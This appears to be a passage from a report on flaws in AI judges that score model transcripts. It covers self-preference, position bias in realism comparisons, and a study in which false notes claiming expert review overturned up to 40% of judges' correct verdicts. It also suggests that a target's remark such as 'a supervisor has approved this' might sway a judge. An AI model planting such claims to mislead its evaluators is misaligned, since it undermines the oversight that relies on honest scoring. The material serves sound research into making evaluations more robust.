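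The cause could be a shared standard. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, second of the nine models, while the other judges ranked it fourth. The panel found overclaiming in at most 10% of the assessments of these two models, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5. A judge that penalised overclaiming heavily would favour both GPT models without recognising either. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges that recorded the overclaiming, so this evidence is partly circular. No person scored any of the runs, and Brueckner and colleagues say they can't separate a real disagreement about quality from favouritism.

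In K-Bench, the three judges ranked the nine models in almost the same order but disagreed about which model was best. Their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Edit tests for transcripts

Researchers who compare transcripts in pairs can still run an order swap. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon had Claude models decide which of two transcripts looked more like real use, one from a Petri audit and one from an ordinary user. Moving the audit transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario had only five audit transcripts, so the exact figures may not carry over to other audits.

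The judging format also affected the results. When the judges scored each transcript alone, no audit transcript scored higher than any real one, which predicts that audit transcripts would never win a paired comparison. When transcripts were compared in pairs, with the order balanced, audit transcripts won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5. Position bias explains part of this, because a judge that always picks the second transcript gives each side half the wins. But the figures imply that audit transcripts won at least 6% of the time even when shown first. This affects work such as that of Ahlqvist and colleagues, who use a pairwise win rate as their main measure of realism.

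*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that score one record at a time by changing the text around the record. Four judges assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database, and could run code or query the database to check. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. In the worst case, the note overturned 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success.

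Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it. If a judge is right on 80% of single runs for an item, the majority of three runs will still be wrong about one time in ten, even without a note. In a separate test on error categories, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler of equal length, which is better evidence that the note's content matters.

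Unlike a comma, an expert's opinion is also relevant evidence, and an unsure judge would have some reason to defer to it. But for the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion, according to another AI model that classified the cases. The note still had an effect in the middle of the record, about half as large as in the judge's instructions or the final message. A target's remark during an audit that "a supervisor has approved this" might therefore sway a judge too, although Brown and colleagues did not test remarks by targets.

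The parcel company could adapt these methods to its own judge. It would start with 200 transcripts, half of them containing a violation that reviewers have confirmed, and make edited copies that do not change the act being scored.

| Edit | What a consistent shift would suggest | How the edit could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one model's name with another's throughout | The judge favours a name | The trait depends on the name, as self-promotion does |
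| Add routine exchanges before the violation | The judge loses track of long records | A new message tells the customer about the refund, so hiding it does less harm |
| Add the same exchanges after the violation | Later good behaviour offsets the violation | The target seems to correct its earlier answer |
| Change nothing and score again | Noise only | – |

The name swap would have to cover file paths and tool output as well as the conversation. Like any label test, it would leave the target's style unchanged.

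Reviewers who can't see the scores would then compare each edited copy with the original to check that the violation is still there and just as serious, or that a clean transcript is still clean. The company would discard any copy that failed this check and report the average change in score separately for violations and clean transcripts. Combining them would make it harder to notice a judge that misses more violations in padded transcripts, because the clean ones already score 1. The company could also check whether the judge still cites the message that contains the violation. If the citation disappears after padding, the judge has probably overlooked the violation, and if it stays but the score falls, the judge has probably become more lenient.

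If noise has a standard deviation of 0.9 points and the edit affects all transcripts about equally, one score per version gives the average change over 200 transcripts a standard error of

0.9 × √2 / √200 = 0.09 points

The company would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.25 points. At K-Bench's price per assessment, the 400 scores for one edit would cost about $84. If reviewers needed five minutes per pair, checking the edits would take 17 hours and cost about $208 at $12.50 an hour, more than twice as much as the judging.
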